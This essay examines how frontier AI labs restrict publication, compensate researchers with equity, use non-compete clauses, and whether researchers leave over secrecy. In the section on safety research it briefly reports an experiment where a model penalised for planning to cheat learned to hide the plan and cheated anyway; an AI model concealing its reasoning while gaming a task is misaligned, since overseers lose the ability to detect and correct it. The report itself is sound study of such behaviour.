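Anthropic has given a safety reason for withholding research almost from the start. In a March 2023 statement of its views, it wrote that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. The same policy keeps useful methods from its competitors. Anthropic never had to withdraw a broad promise of openness like the one OpenAI made in 2015, since its recruits could know from early on that some of their work would stay private.

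### How a company approves a paper

Publication approval is the internal review in which a company decides whether and when an employee's paper may appear. None of the four companies seems to have published its full rules, so outsiders must infer them from disputes, leaks and former employees' accounts.

A dispute in December 2020 revealed part of Google's process for reviewing papers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside researchers on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that a review takes two weeks and that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline. Google wanted them to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. It came out in March 2021 with a note that some authors' employer had required them to take their names off. If outsiders helped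 to write a paper, a company's refusal to approve it can therefore deprive the company's researchers of credit without stopping publication. After such a refusal, a paper written entirely by employees usually stays private because the company owns the work.

At OpenAI, several groups seem to have a say in what gets published. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy there for years before leaving in October 2024, helped write several versions of its publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable. But in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he complains that people reviewed the company's output "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about.

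Adding reviewers makes refusal more likely even if none of them is strict. If a paper needs four people's consent and each independently approves nine papers in ten, only about 66% of papers (0.9⁴) get through. In practice reviewers often agree with one another, so the effect would be smaller. But each reviewer also adds time, and a researcher may drop a project that she expects one of them to block.

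An embargo hurts the author more than the company. At the invented 5% monthly risk used earlier, another group has about a one-in-four chance of publishing the result first during a six-month wait. If that happens, the company has still kept the method from its competitors for as long as it could, but the author has lost priority. Permanent refusal is worse for her. One scientist told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer".

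Most of this evidence comes from unnamed employees, and people with complaints are the most likely to talk to reporters. Some employees also have reason to fear speaking openly. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff in London objected to contract clauses forbidding them to criticise the company (recounted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google says that it doesn't apply the clauses to people who have left and that new staff now get different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. These clauses are separate from publication approval, but they make it riskier for a researcher to say publicly that the company wouldn't let her publish a paper.

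### What the labs still publish

The three frontier labs share least about the methods behind their strongest models. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) complains that DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models and that companies increasingly prefer blog posts to peer-reviewed papers. The labs are more open about weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models and described their design, but kept the training data private.

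Safety research is easier to find. In 2025 Anthropic published a study tracing some of the internal steps of its model Claude, including how it plans the end of a rhyming line before writing it. OpenAI published experiments in which it penalised a model for planning to cheat in the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model learned to hide the plan and cheated anyway. DeepMind released a 145-page paper on making advanced AI safe, one day after the Financial Times report. That July, researchers from all three companies and Meta co-wrote a paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. Competing companies can write such a paper together because it reveals little that would help a rival's product. The Charter's forecast that sharing safety research would become more important has held up better than the reason it gave for publishing less.

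All three labs also publish system cards, which report a model's abilities, weaknesses and safety tests (Google calls them model cards). According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the GPT-4 report influenced later releases across the industry by presenting benchmark scores, safety information and limitations together. A system card lets customers and governments see how a model behaves without showing competitors how to build it. It does less for a researcher's career than a paper under her own name. OpenAI asked readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)" and listed individual contributions at the end.

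The company also decides when a system card appears. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose what its models can and can't do. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind in August of breaking its safety commitments. Google had already released the model, so the delay affected only what the public knew about its risks.

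Scientific applications remain DeepMind's most visible open work. After the Financial Times report, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But Fortune reported that in September 2026 DeepMind published predictions of what each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome would do. Publishing such work reveals little about Gemini, but DeepMind may still publish less of it if it does less of this research. Nolan writes that in the year to July 2026 the company moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other projects, some on Gemini and some in other sciences.

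### Do fewer company papers mean more secrecy?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, a December 2025 study, covers 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding was 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The drop after 2020 appears to support the idea that companies are withdrawing, but the 2022 share was still more than double that of 2016.

This is weak evidence of secrecy because the total number of papers was growing quickly. If a conference grows from 10,000 papers to 20,000 while the number with company funding rises from 1,100 to 1,800, the company-funded share falls from 11% to 9% even though companies funded 64% more papers.

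The data also end in 2022, before the GPT-4 report, the DeepMind merger and the rules that the Financial Times described. They leave out NeurIPS because the study's database didn't cover it. The study identifies company funding from each paper's acknowledgements, so it can miss a paper whose authors all work for a company and thank no funder.

Its own main explanation is that companies were turning to faster and cheaper outlets, such as arXiv and their own websites. Its examples are the language models LLaMA, from Meta, and GPT-4, from OpenAI, though both came out in 2023, after its data end. A company that leaves the conferences isn't necessarily withholding its research. Meta's paper on LLaMA stated the models' sizes and described the training data, while OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did neither.

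Papers per researcher would be a more informative measure. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. At 27% a year, DeepMind's staff would double in about three years, so if it kept publishing the same number of papers, it would publish half as many per person. Some of that fall would come from hiring engineers who never meant to write papers, so the measure would need to separate them from scientists.

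A count also gives every paper equal weight. If DeepMind published 300 ordinary papers and withheld the next Transformer, its total would barely change. The best measure would be how many finished papers each company blocks or delays, and why, but no lab seems to publish those figures.

### Commerce, safety and reputation

Commercial secrecy explains most of the documented restrictions. Sutskever and Hassabis both said so on the record, which is strong evidence because safety would have been a more flattering reason to give. Unnamed DeepMind scientists gave the same explanation, and the sources at FAIR described similar pressure.

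It is less certain how much this secrecy slows progress. Albergotti writes that people at top labs commonly say it hardly does, because staff change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. But Hassabis thought the loss of open research was one of the things slowing AI down, and that slower progress might be good. Even if the staff are right about the leading companies, ideas that employees take from one to another don't reach universities or smaller companies, and the people who came up with them get no publication credit.

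Some decisions to delay or withhold serve both safety and commercial motives. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, told Kahn that the company used the six months before GPT-4's release to make the model safer and easier to use. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI offered further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the value of openness. A company worried only about rivals could make the same offer, provided it chose advisers who wouldn't pass the details on.

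Managers and staff disagree most clearly about why DeepMind held back research on flaws in competitors' models. DeepMind cited responsible disclosure, a safety practice in which researchers give the affected company time to make repairs before they publish. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times said managers had blocked such work to avoid looking hostile. If safety was the reason, DeepMind would have warned the competitor privately and published once the repair was done. If it simply dropped the paper, the competitor's users stayed exposed to a fault that DeepMind knew about.

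Some restrictions protect a company's reputation rather than hide a useful method or prevent misuse. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival doesn't help anyone copy Gemini. Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI risks there, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the dangers of very advanced AI, and blamed the growing influence of communications staff. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, wrote to colleagues that their team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo summarises the underlying report by WIRED, whose sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Withholding such results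 can make AI less safe, since customers and governments need them to judge the risks.

A review designed to protect sales can also stop a dangerous paper by accident, but only while the company has a commercial interest in withholding it. If the student with the chatbot attack worked at DeepMind and her method got past Gemini's safeguards, managers would have a commercial reason to hold the paper back. That reason would disappear once engineers had fixed Gemini, even if the attack still worked on the chatbots of smaller companies that didn't know about it.

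## What do labs offer in place of publication credit?

Frontier labs make up for lost publication credit mainly with money, much of it as equity (shares in the employer or rights to acquire them). Researchers also get computing power, influence over products and status among the few people who build the most capable models.

### Salary, bonus and equity

Frontier labs typically give researchers a salary, often a bonus, and equity that vests, meaning the researcher earns it gradually, commonly over four years. Often nothing vests in the first few months, so someone who leaves during that time gets no equity. OpenAI dropped a six-month wait of this kind while Meta was trying to recruit its staff, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

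Some equity grants are options, which let a researcher buy shares later at a price fixed when the company makes the grant. She gains only if the shares rise above that price. Other grants give her shares as they vest, and these are worth something even if the share price has fallen.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the company sometimes arranges a sale to investors. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for the rest. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years.

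After a stock market listing, staff usually have to wait before selling most of their shares. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*).

### Why equity rewards secrecy

Suppose a researcher receives options to buy 40,000 shares at $10 each, and a quarter of them vest each year. The table shows what she gains before tax as the share price rises. The last column shows what she loses if the price then falls by 1% because rivals have learned one of the company's methods.

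| Share price | Gain if she stays four years | Gain if she leaves after two | Loss from a 1% fall, all options vested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| $50 | $1.6 million | $800,000 | $20,000 |
| $200 | $7.6 million | $3.8 million | $80,000 |

If she has n shares at price P, and publishing a method would lower the price by a fraction δ, she loses money overall when

nPδ > B

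where B is what the publication credit is worth to her. If B is $30,000 and δ is 1%, she gains by publishing when the shares stand at $20 or $50 and loses when they reach $200. The paper and the credit are the same in each case, so the company's growth alone has given her a reason to keep quiet.

However, a single paper is unlikely to lower a company's value by 1%. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a 1% fall would be $15 billion, and few methods are worth that much. If a paper cost the company $150 million, or 0.01%, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose only $4,400, which she might well accept for a good paper. The staff's combined loss would be about $23 million, based on Fore's estimate that they hold $232 billion of equity. Managers who approve papers share in this loss but get none of the author's credit, so equity probably deters them from approving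 papers more than it deters researchers from writing them.

Equity, like a publication review designed to protect sales, does little to prevent misuse, because staff gain no money by withholding a dangerous result that doesn't affect the share price.

### How much do the labs pay?

Figures on lab pay from share filings and court testimony are much more reliable than reports of a single job offer. Companies can face penalties for false statements in filings, as can witnesses who lie in court. Reports of a single offer often come from people with an interest in the number, such as a rival recruiter or a candidate who is still negotiating.

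The table's information on Anthropic's filing comes from Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The testimony in Musk v. Altman comes from Newsday (2026), OpenAI's average from Fortune (2026), and the Meta figure from a New York Times report of August 2025.

| What was paid or held | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equity awards held by Anthropic staff before the listing | About 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other awards | Company filing |
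| Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion, with no money of his own invested | Court testimony |
| Average stock pay at OpenAI in 2025 | $1.5 million across about 4,000 staff | Press report |
| Meta's offer to one 24-year-old researcher | About $250 million over four years | Press report of a single offer |

The filing can be used to check press estimates of Anthropic's staff wealth. At the $83 offer price, the options were worth about $144 billion more than they cost to exercise, and the other awards were worth about $91 billion. The total of $235 billion is close to Fore's $232 billion, or $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. But most employees have far less than this average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, including 600 who held more than $100 million, so the typical holding was probably nearer $10 million. Four days after the listing,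 *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) put the staff's total gain at $430 billion. The share price had closed its first day only 17% above the offer price, so the two estimates must count different holdings.

OpenAI's average stock pay covers all its staff, so it is a poor guide to what researchers earn. The Wall Street Journal took the average from figures the company had shown investors. Stock pay came to 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Staff also receive high salaries, and in August 2025 some researchers and engineers got one-time bonuses of several million dollars, CTech reports.

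Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 attracted the most attention and are the hardest to verify. Sam Altman said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect such terms. Even if an offer of $250 million is real, much of it may be stock that the recruit loses by leaving early.

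Universities pay far less than labs. An assistant professor of computer science at an American research university commonly earns between $100,000 and $200,000 for a nine-month academic year, and can add to that with grants or consulting. OpenAI's average stock award for 2025 was worth at least seven times that salary.

### Rewards other than money

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Lab staff also have better tools. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. With AI agents, the median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work done per day of human labour.

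Influence over products can replace some of the satisfaction of being cited. A researcher who fixes a fault in a leading chatbot may improve it for hundreds of millions of people within days, while few papers reach more than a few thousand readers. Anthropic also gives staff other than its founders a formal say through a class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters and has no financial value, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

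Researchers can also build a reputation without papers because the leading labs hire from the same small pool. A colleague who watched a researcher fix a failing training run may be recruiting for another lab two years later, and he won't need a citation to be impressed by her. But someone who has never worked with either of them has little evidence of her ability.

System cards and technical reports give employees a little public credit. The contributor list in OpenAI's GPT-4 report identifies many team leads, but an outsider can't tell what was new about their work or how good it was. Long author lists, such as the more than 3,000 names on Google's Gemini 2.5 report, dilute the credit further.

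Labs' own research pages give individual researchers more publication credit. Anthropic has published work on the inner workings of neural networks on a site called Transformer Circuits since 2021. The articles name their authors, describe the experiments in detail and have attracted many citations, though no conference reviewed them. Some include comments from outside researchers. But the company decides what appears, and a hiring committee can't rely on an independent decision to accept the work.

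### Can money replace credit?

The biologists in Stern's study accepted roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay for the freedom to publish. On a salary of $300,000 that would be $60,000 to $75,000 a year, and OpenAI's average stock award is at least 20 times as large. Labs would have to pay most of that award even if they let everyone publish, because they compete for scarce skills. Still, the comparison suggests that a lab can easily afford to pay enough to outweigh an ordinary taste for science.

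Some researchers also have a reason to prefer money now. Axios reports that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of developing models. A reputation built on papers brings benefits over several decades, so it is worth less to someone who expects to work for another five years.

But an extra $1 million matters much less to someone who already has $20 million, and she may care more about recognition. Labs also worry about recruits who care only about pay. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

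Equity is a risky substitute for publication credit. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. They closed 9% lower on the second, at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. An employee's savings and job also depend on the same company, so she could lose both at once. A published paper may go out of date, but its author keeps it if she resigns and can show it to any employer.

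### Confidentiality and non-compete terms

A researcher who leaves a lab can use her general skills elsewhere but has to keep the lab's trade secrets confidential. The two are hard to separate. For example, she may know from a failed experiment that an approach is a waste of time, and she can hardly forget this when her new employer proposes to try it.

Her next employer therefore has trouble finding out what she did. She can say that she worked on training large models, name the systems and solve problems in an interview, but a detailed account of her best idea might break her contract, which isn't a risk with published work. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames in interviews to draw confidential information out of prospective hires, according to Axios. Even if Apple loses, the case gives recruiters a reason to ask fewer questions about secret work.

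Some agreements have restricted more than trade secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. While the threat lasted, it gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet about safety problems as well as technical methods.

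Google DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some staff must wait several months, and that some senior researchers must spend a full year on paid leave before taking another role. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect sensitive work. A former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for that long. If a researcher's knowledge loses 3% of its value each month, the invented rate used earlier for an ageing result, it loses about 31% over a year.

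California doesn't enforce non-competes, but British courts accept reasonable ones, so a California company can delay a London researcher's move to a competitor for longer than a California researcher's. The London researcher's pay covers her living costs while she waits, but she has no new work to publish and can't disclose the work she did at the company.

### Returning to a university

A gap in publications matters much more to a university than to another lab. Suppose a researcher finished her doctorate in 2022 with six papers, spent four years on secret work, and now applies for a faculty post against people who have published every year. Her former manager can praise her, but the outside experts the university asks for letters haven't seen anything she has done since 2022.

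Her experience helps, because few academics have trained a frontier model and students want to learn from someone who has. Her savings may also let her accept a professor's salary. A university can offer her a teaching or practice post that doesn't depend on recent papers, though these posts often come with less job security and fewer doctoral students.

Professors who join a lab on leave face little of this risk. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years at OpenAI and returned in 2024 to the permanent post he had kept. We can't infer much from his case about younger researchers with no post to return to. There is little evidence on that group, because people who expect a rejection may never apply. A useful study would follow former lab staff who wanted academic jobs and compare those who had published at the lab with those who had not.

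### Do high salaries drain public research?

Frazier and Chandar argue that the labs are drawing so many professors and students out of universities that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. They call the resulting concentration of knowledge the "Silicon Tower". There is evidence that these departures hurt the students who remain. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, 2024) found that students at North American universities that had lost AI professors to industry founded fewer AI companies and raised less money. Its data end in 2018, before the largest pay packages, and cover start-ups rather than research.

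Defenders of the labs reply that a researcher can't do the same work at a university, because no university has the labs' computing power or access to their unreleased models. On this view, the public loses little when she leaves, since she couldn't have run her most ambitious experiments at a university.

The reply is convincing for experiments that need a frontier lab's resources, but much useful research doesn't need them. With modest equipment, a professor can find flaws in chatbots, test a company's safety claims or train new researchers. And the public learns from the lab's larger experiments only if the lab publishes them. Otherwise, the public may get a better product, but universities lose both the researcher and her later discoveries.

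## Do researchers leave when they cannot publish?

Yann LeCun argues that the best scientists won't work in secret. If he is right, a lab that restricts publication will lose those scientists, whether it blocks papers to protect its products or to prevent misuse.

If researchers leave because they cannot publish, departures should rise after a lab tightens its rules, mainly among people who publish regularly and who then move somewhere more open. The case is weaker if engineers who never write papers leave just as often, or if the departures began before the rules changed. Leavers' own explanations also help, though someone who leaves for a much larger salary may prefer to give a principled reason.

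### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail. He joined Google Brain in 2018, became part of Google DeepMind when Brain and DeepMind merged, and left in March 2025. Carlini (2025) writes in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He says he managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say", though outsiders might have thought he had no difficulty.

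He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity language and lawyers' hedging. He blamed DeepMind's leaders but praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the objections to his papers concerned misuse.

Carlini left DeepMind because it was difficult to publish there, but he didn't choose the employer with the fewest restrictions. He had potential funders for a security nonprofit and briefly considered a university post, and either would have let him avoid company review. He chose a year at Anthropic instead because he could influence powerful models before their release, preferred technical work to advising others, and could easily leave if it went badly.

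According to Carlini, Anthropic keeps its work on model training and product design private, but publishes safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage. He spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers, before he accepted this. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He wrote this before he started working there, so it describes what Anthropic promised him and not how it later handled his papers.

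### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, also named publishing limits as a reason. Business Insider quotes him as saying "the constraints have become too much". But he also wanted more independence and time for other research, and thought he could have more influence from outside the industry.

WIRED's sources linked the departures of at least two people from OpenAI's economics team to the company's caution about publishing bad news. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the WIRED report, which beSpacific quotes in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

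Both men chose to work outside the large AI companies, which fits the reasons they gave. They worked on policy and economics, where a company's main worry is often embarrassment. Researchers in those fields can do useful work without a frontier lab's computers, so they have more places to go than researchers who train large models.

### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

LeCun's departure from Meta seems to fit the claim that researchers leave when they cannot publish, though he had several other reasons to go. He founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, on a promise of openness, and announced he was leaving soon after Meta introduced a stricter review of its papers.

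Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence division. After the reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang. LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang had no research experience and that nobody tells "a researcher like me what to do", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In the same interview he called large language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were fully committed to them.

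LeCun wanted to build world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He said at the VivaTech conference in 2026 that Meta's leaders had backed this work, but that in 2025 the company pulled FAIR into short-term goals related to its language models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* mentions talk of restricting publications as another reason he left. LeCun also told MIT Technology Review that closing FAIR's robotics group was a strategic mistake.

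LeCun might well have left even if Meta had approved every paper, because it was investing in a technology he thought couldn't reach the goal. The publication dispute probably added to his frustration, but we can't tell from his case how much. He also did not break with Meta completely. Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* reports that when he announced his departure, he said his new company would partner with Meta.

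### Do departing founders choose openness?

Researchers who start companies can set their own publication policies, so their choices are a useful test of how much they value openness. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, plans to publish papers and open-source some of its technology, according to a TechCrunch report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). He has also kept his professorship at New York University, where he supervises doctoral students, so he can publish from there too.

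Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, also promised to publish papers and code. Even so, co-founder Lilian Weng announced around the end of July 2026 that she was leaving, Axios reports.

Other founders started companies that disclosed little about their work. Ilya Sutskever, who had told his OpenAI colleagues in 2016 that it was fine not to share the science, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which disclosed almost nothing about its methods in its first year. Michael Johanson left DeepMind and co-founded Artificial.Agency, which as of November 2023 had not revealed what it was building.

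In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, Smith (2023) counted 16 former DeepMind staff who had founded companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral, told Sifted that DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Another founder wanted to release products and learn from users faster than a large listed company would allow. Neither founder complained about publication rules. Mistral released the weights of its first model for anyone to use but kept the training data private.

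Founders also have a stronger financial reason for secrecy than employees. If a paper lowers a company's value by 0.01%, a founder with a $1 billion stake loses $100,000. A researcher who resented secrecy as an employee may therefore find it more attractive once she owns much of the company.

### What Zeki Data counted

The most systematic evidence on departures comes from Zeki Data, which in August 2026 compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the most recent 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

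Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. That link is Zeki's inference, because the figures record where people worked but not why they moved.

The ratio of hires to departures is also a poor measure of how likely staff are to leave, because it depends heavily on growth. If a lab's staff grow by a fraction g in a year and a fraction q leave, it must have hired g + q, so

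hires / departures = (g + q) / q = 1 + g/q

A lab that grows by 27% a year and hires 12 people for each one who leaves loses about 2.5% of its staff each year. If its growth slowed to 5% and the same 2.5% left, the ratio of hires to departures would drop to 3 to 1, even though staff were no more likely to leave. The table applies the formula to Zeki's figures.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Average yearly staff growth since 2022 | Implied yearly departures |
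|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it combines average growth since 2022 with ratios from shorter and more recent periods. If DeepMind grew by only 10% in the latest year, for example, its departures would also be about 10% of its staff. So DeepMind's staff may be no more likely to leave than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's ratio is nearly three times as high. Anthropic seems to retain its staff unusually well.

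The initial 12-to-1 ratio may also be misleading. Google announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, at the beginning of that quarter. If Zeki counted people transferred from Brain as new arrivals, the ratio's later fall looks steeper than it was.

### Did the publication rules cause the decline?

DeepMind's two ratios are more than three years apart, with the Financial Times report of April 2025 roughly in between, so nobody can tell from them whether the decline sped up after the rules changed. People were already leaving in 2023, when former staff told Smith that the new focus on products had lowered morale among those doing long-term research. One scientist had left partly because he doubted his project would survive.

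The rules were in place before the newspaper described them, though. Carlini announced his departure less than four weeks before that report and said approval had been getting harder for years. So some earlier departures could be due to restrictions that outsiders hadn't yet heard about.

Product pressure and publication limits are hard to separate because they often affect the same person. When DeepMind moves a scientist from basic research to Gemini, she loses her choice of topic and her new work is harder to publish. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

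Staff gave many other reasons for the departures of 2026. Nolan (2026) interviewed three current DeepMind employees and one former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They said people left because of aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at falling behind, 60-hour weeks, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing. None cited a blocked paper. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

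The leavers' destinations are also evidence against the simple claim that researchers leave because they cannot publish. At least 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which say little about how they train their main models. An engineer who wanted to publish Gemini's training methods would gain nothing by moving to work on Claude. But a safety researcher might publish more at Anthropic, as Carlini expected to, so a lab's openness about her own field matters more to her than its policy on other work. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Anthropic seemed to attract some engineers through its attention to safety, its flexible working and the popularity of Claude.

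Comparing labs gives little support to the claim that researchers leave when they cannot publish. In 2025, Anthropic had the highest ratio of hires to departures among the four companies compared, although it had for years withheld research on making models more capable. Meta's ratio was only 3 to 1, although it didn't tighten its review of FAIR's papers until that autumn. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and Meta was also reorganising its AI work, but retention clearly doesn't depend on openness alone.

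In the latest 12 months, 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models or in systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined, which does fit the claim. DeepMind did better in robotics and in machine learning for science, where its publication rules are probably looser. But rivals also pay most for people who can build language models, so pay could explain the difference too. And at two hires per departure, DeepMind would still have hired more of these specialists than it lost, about 31 for every 19.

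### Those who care most about papers

An average over 20,900 people could hide a strong effect on a few. Sauermann and Roach found that young scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. If a lab restricts papers, those who care most may leave early while everyone else stays, and the lab can replace them with recruits who don't mind. After a few years, the departure rate could return to normal even though the lab had lost nearly everyone who wanted to publish. Some researchers who wanted to publish would never have applied, so they wouldn't be counted as departures.

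The AlphaFold2 paper certainly benefited the 29 people who wrote it. By August 2026, 13 of them had left DeepMind, according to Nolan. That is about 11% a year since the paper came out in 2021, but much of that period came before the 2025 rules. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026 without saying publicly why. Fortune (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation might be money, though he was almost certainly very well paid already.

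A better study would compare scientists who had published regularly with engineers at the same lab who had not, quarter by quarter before and after a rule changed. If only the scientists' departures rose, higher pay elsewhere would be a less likely explanation, provided rivals were recruiting both groups equally hard. Interviews with leavers would also help, but some may not speak freely. Wilkins reports that DeepMind staff told the Washington Post they thought the ban on criticising the company was meant to intimidate people. Leavers who fear that ban may give a safer reason for going, such as wanting a new challenge.

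### Who can afford to leave?

Carlini calls it a "huge privilege" to be able to leave an otherwise excellent job over publication. He had a long record of public work, and several employers or funders wanted him. An investor told Smith in 2023 that recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 or $800,000, and competition for well-known people has increased since.

A blocked paper hurts a new graduate most, but she is among the least able to threaten to leave over it. Her best work may be the result she can't show to another employer. If she holds an H-1B visa, she normally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor or a different way to stay. In London, a non-compete clause may keep her from joining a rival for months.

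A famous researcher can also use his bargaining power to get an exception for himself instead of a better rule for everyone. Carlini got assurances that Anthropic may not give to others. DeepMind has responded to departures with retention bonuses and faster-vesting shares, which suggests that its managers either think money is the main problem or would rather pay people than publish more. Those rewards go to the staff rivals want most and leave everyone else's publication rules unchanged.

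A researcher who quits improves her chances of publishing her next result, but her old employer can still withhold the paper it blocked.

Staff who can't credibly threaten to leave could bargain together. In May 2026 a group of DeepMind employees in London began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt at a frontier lab, according to Nolan. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. The campaign grew out of anger over military contracts, but a recognised union could also ask for a time limit on paper reviews or a right to appeal when managers refuse publication.

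## Can a researcher claim to be first without revealing the result?

A researcher who holds back a paper would have less to fear from rivals if she could later prove she had the result first. For about four centuries, scientists have looked for ways to do this.

### Anagrams and sealed notes

In the seventeenth century, a scholar could announce a discovery as an anagram, a sentence with its letters rearranged. The British Society for the History of Mathematics explains in *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* that this gave discoverers time to perfect a finding. If someone else made the same discovery in the meantime, the anagram could be used to settle who made it first.

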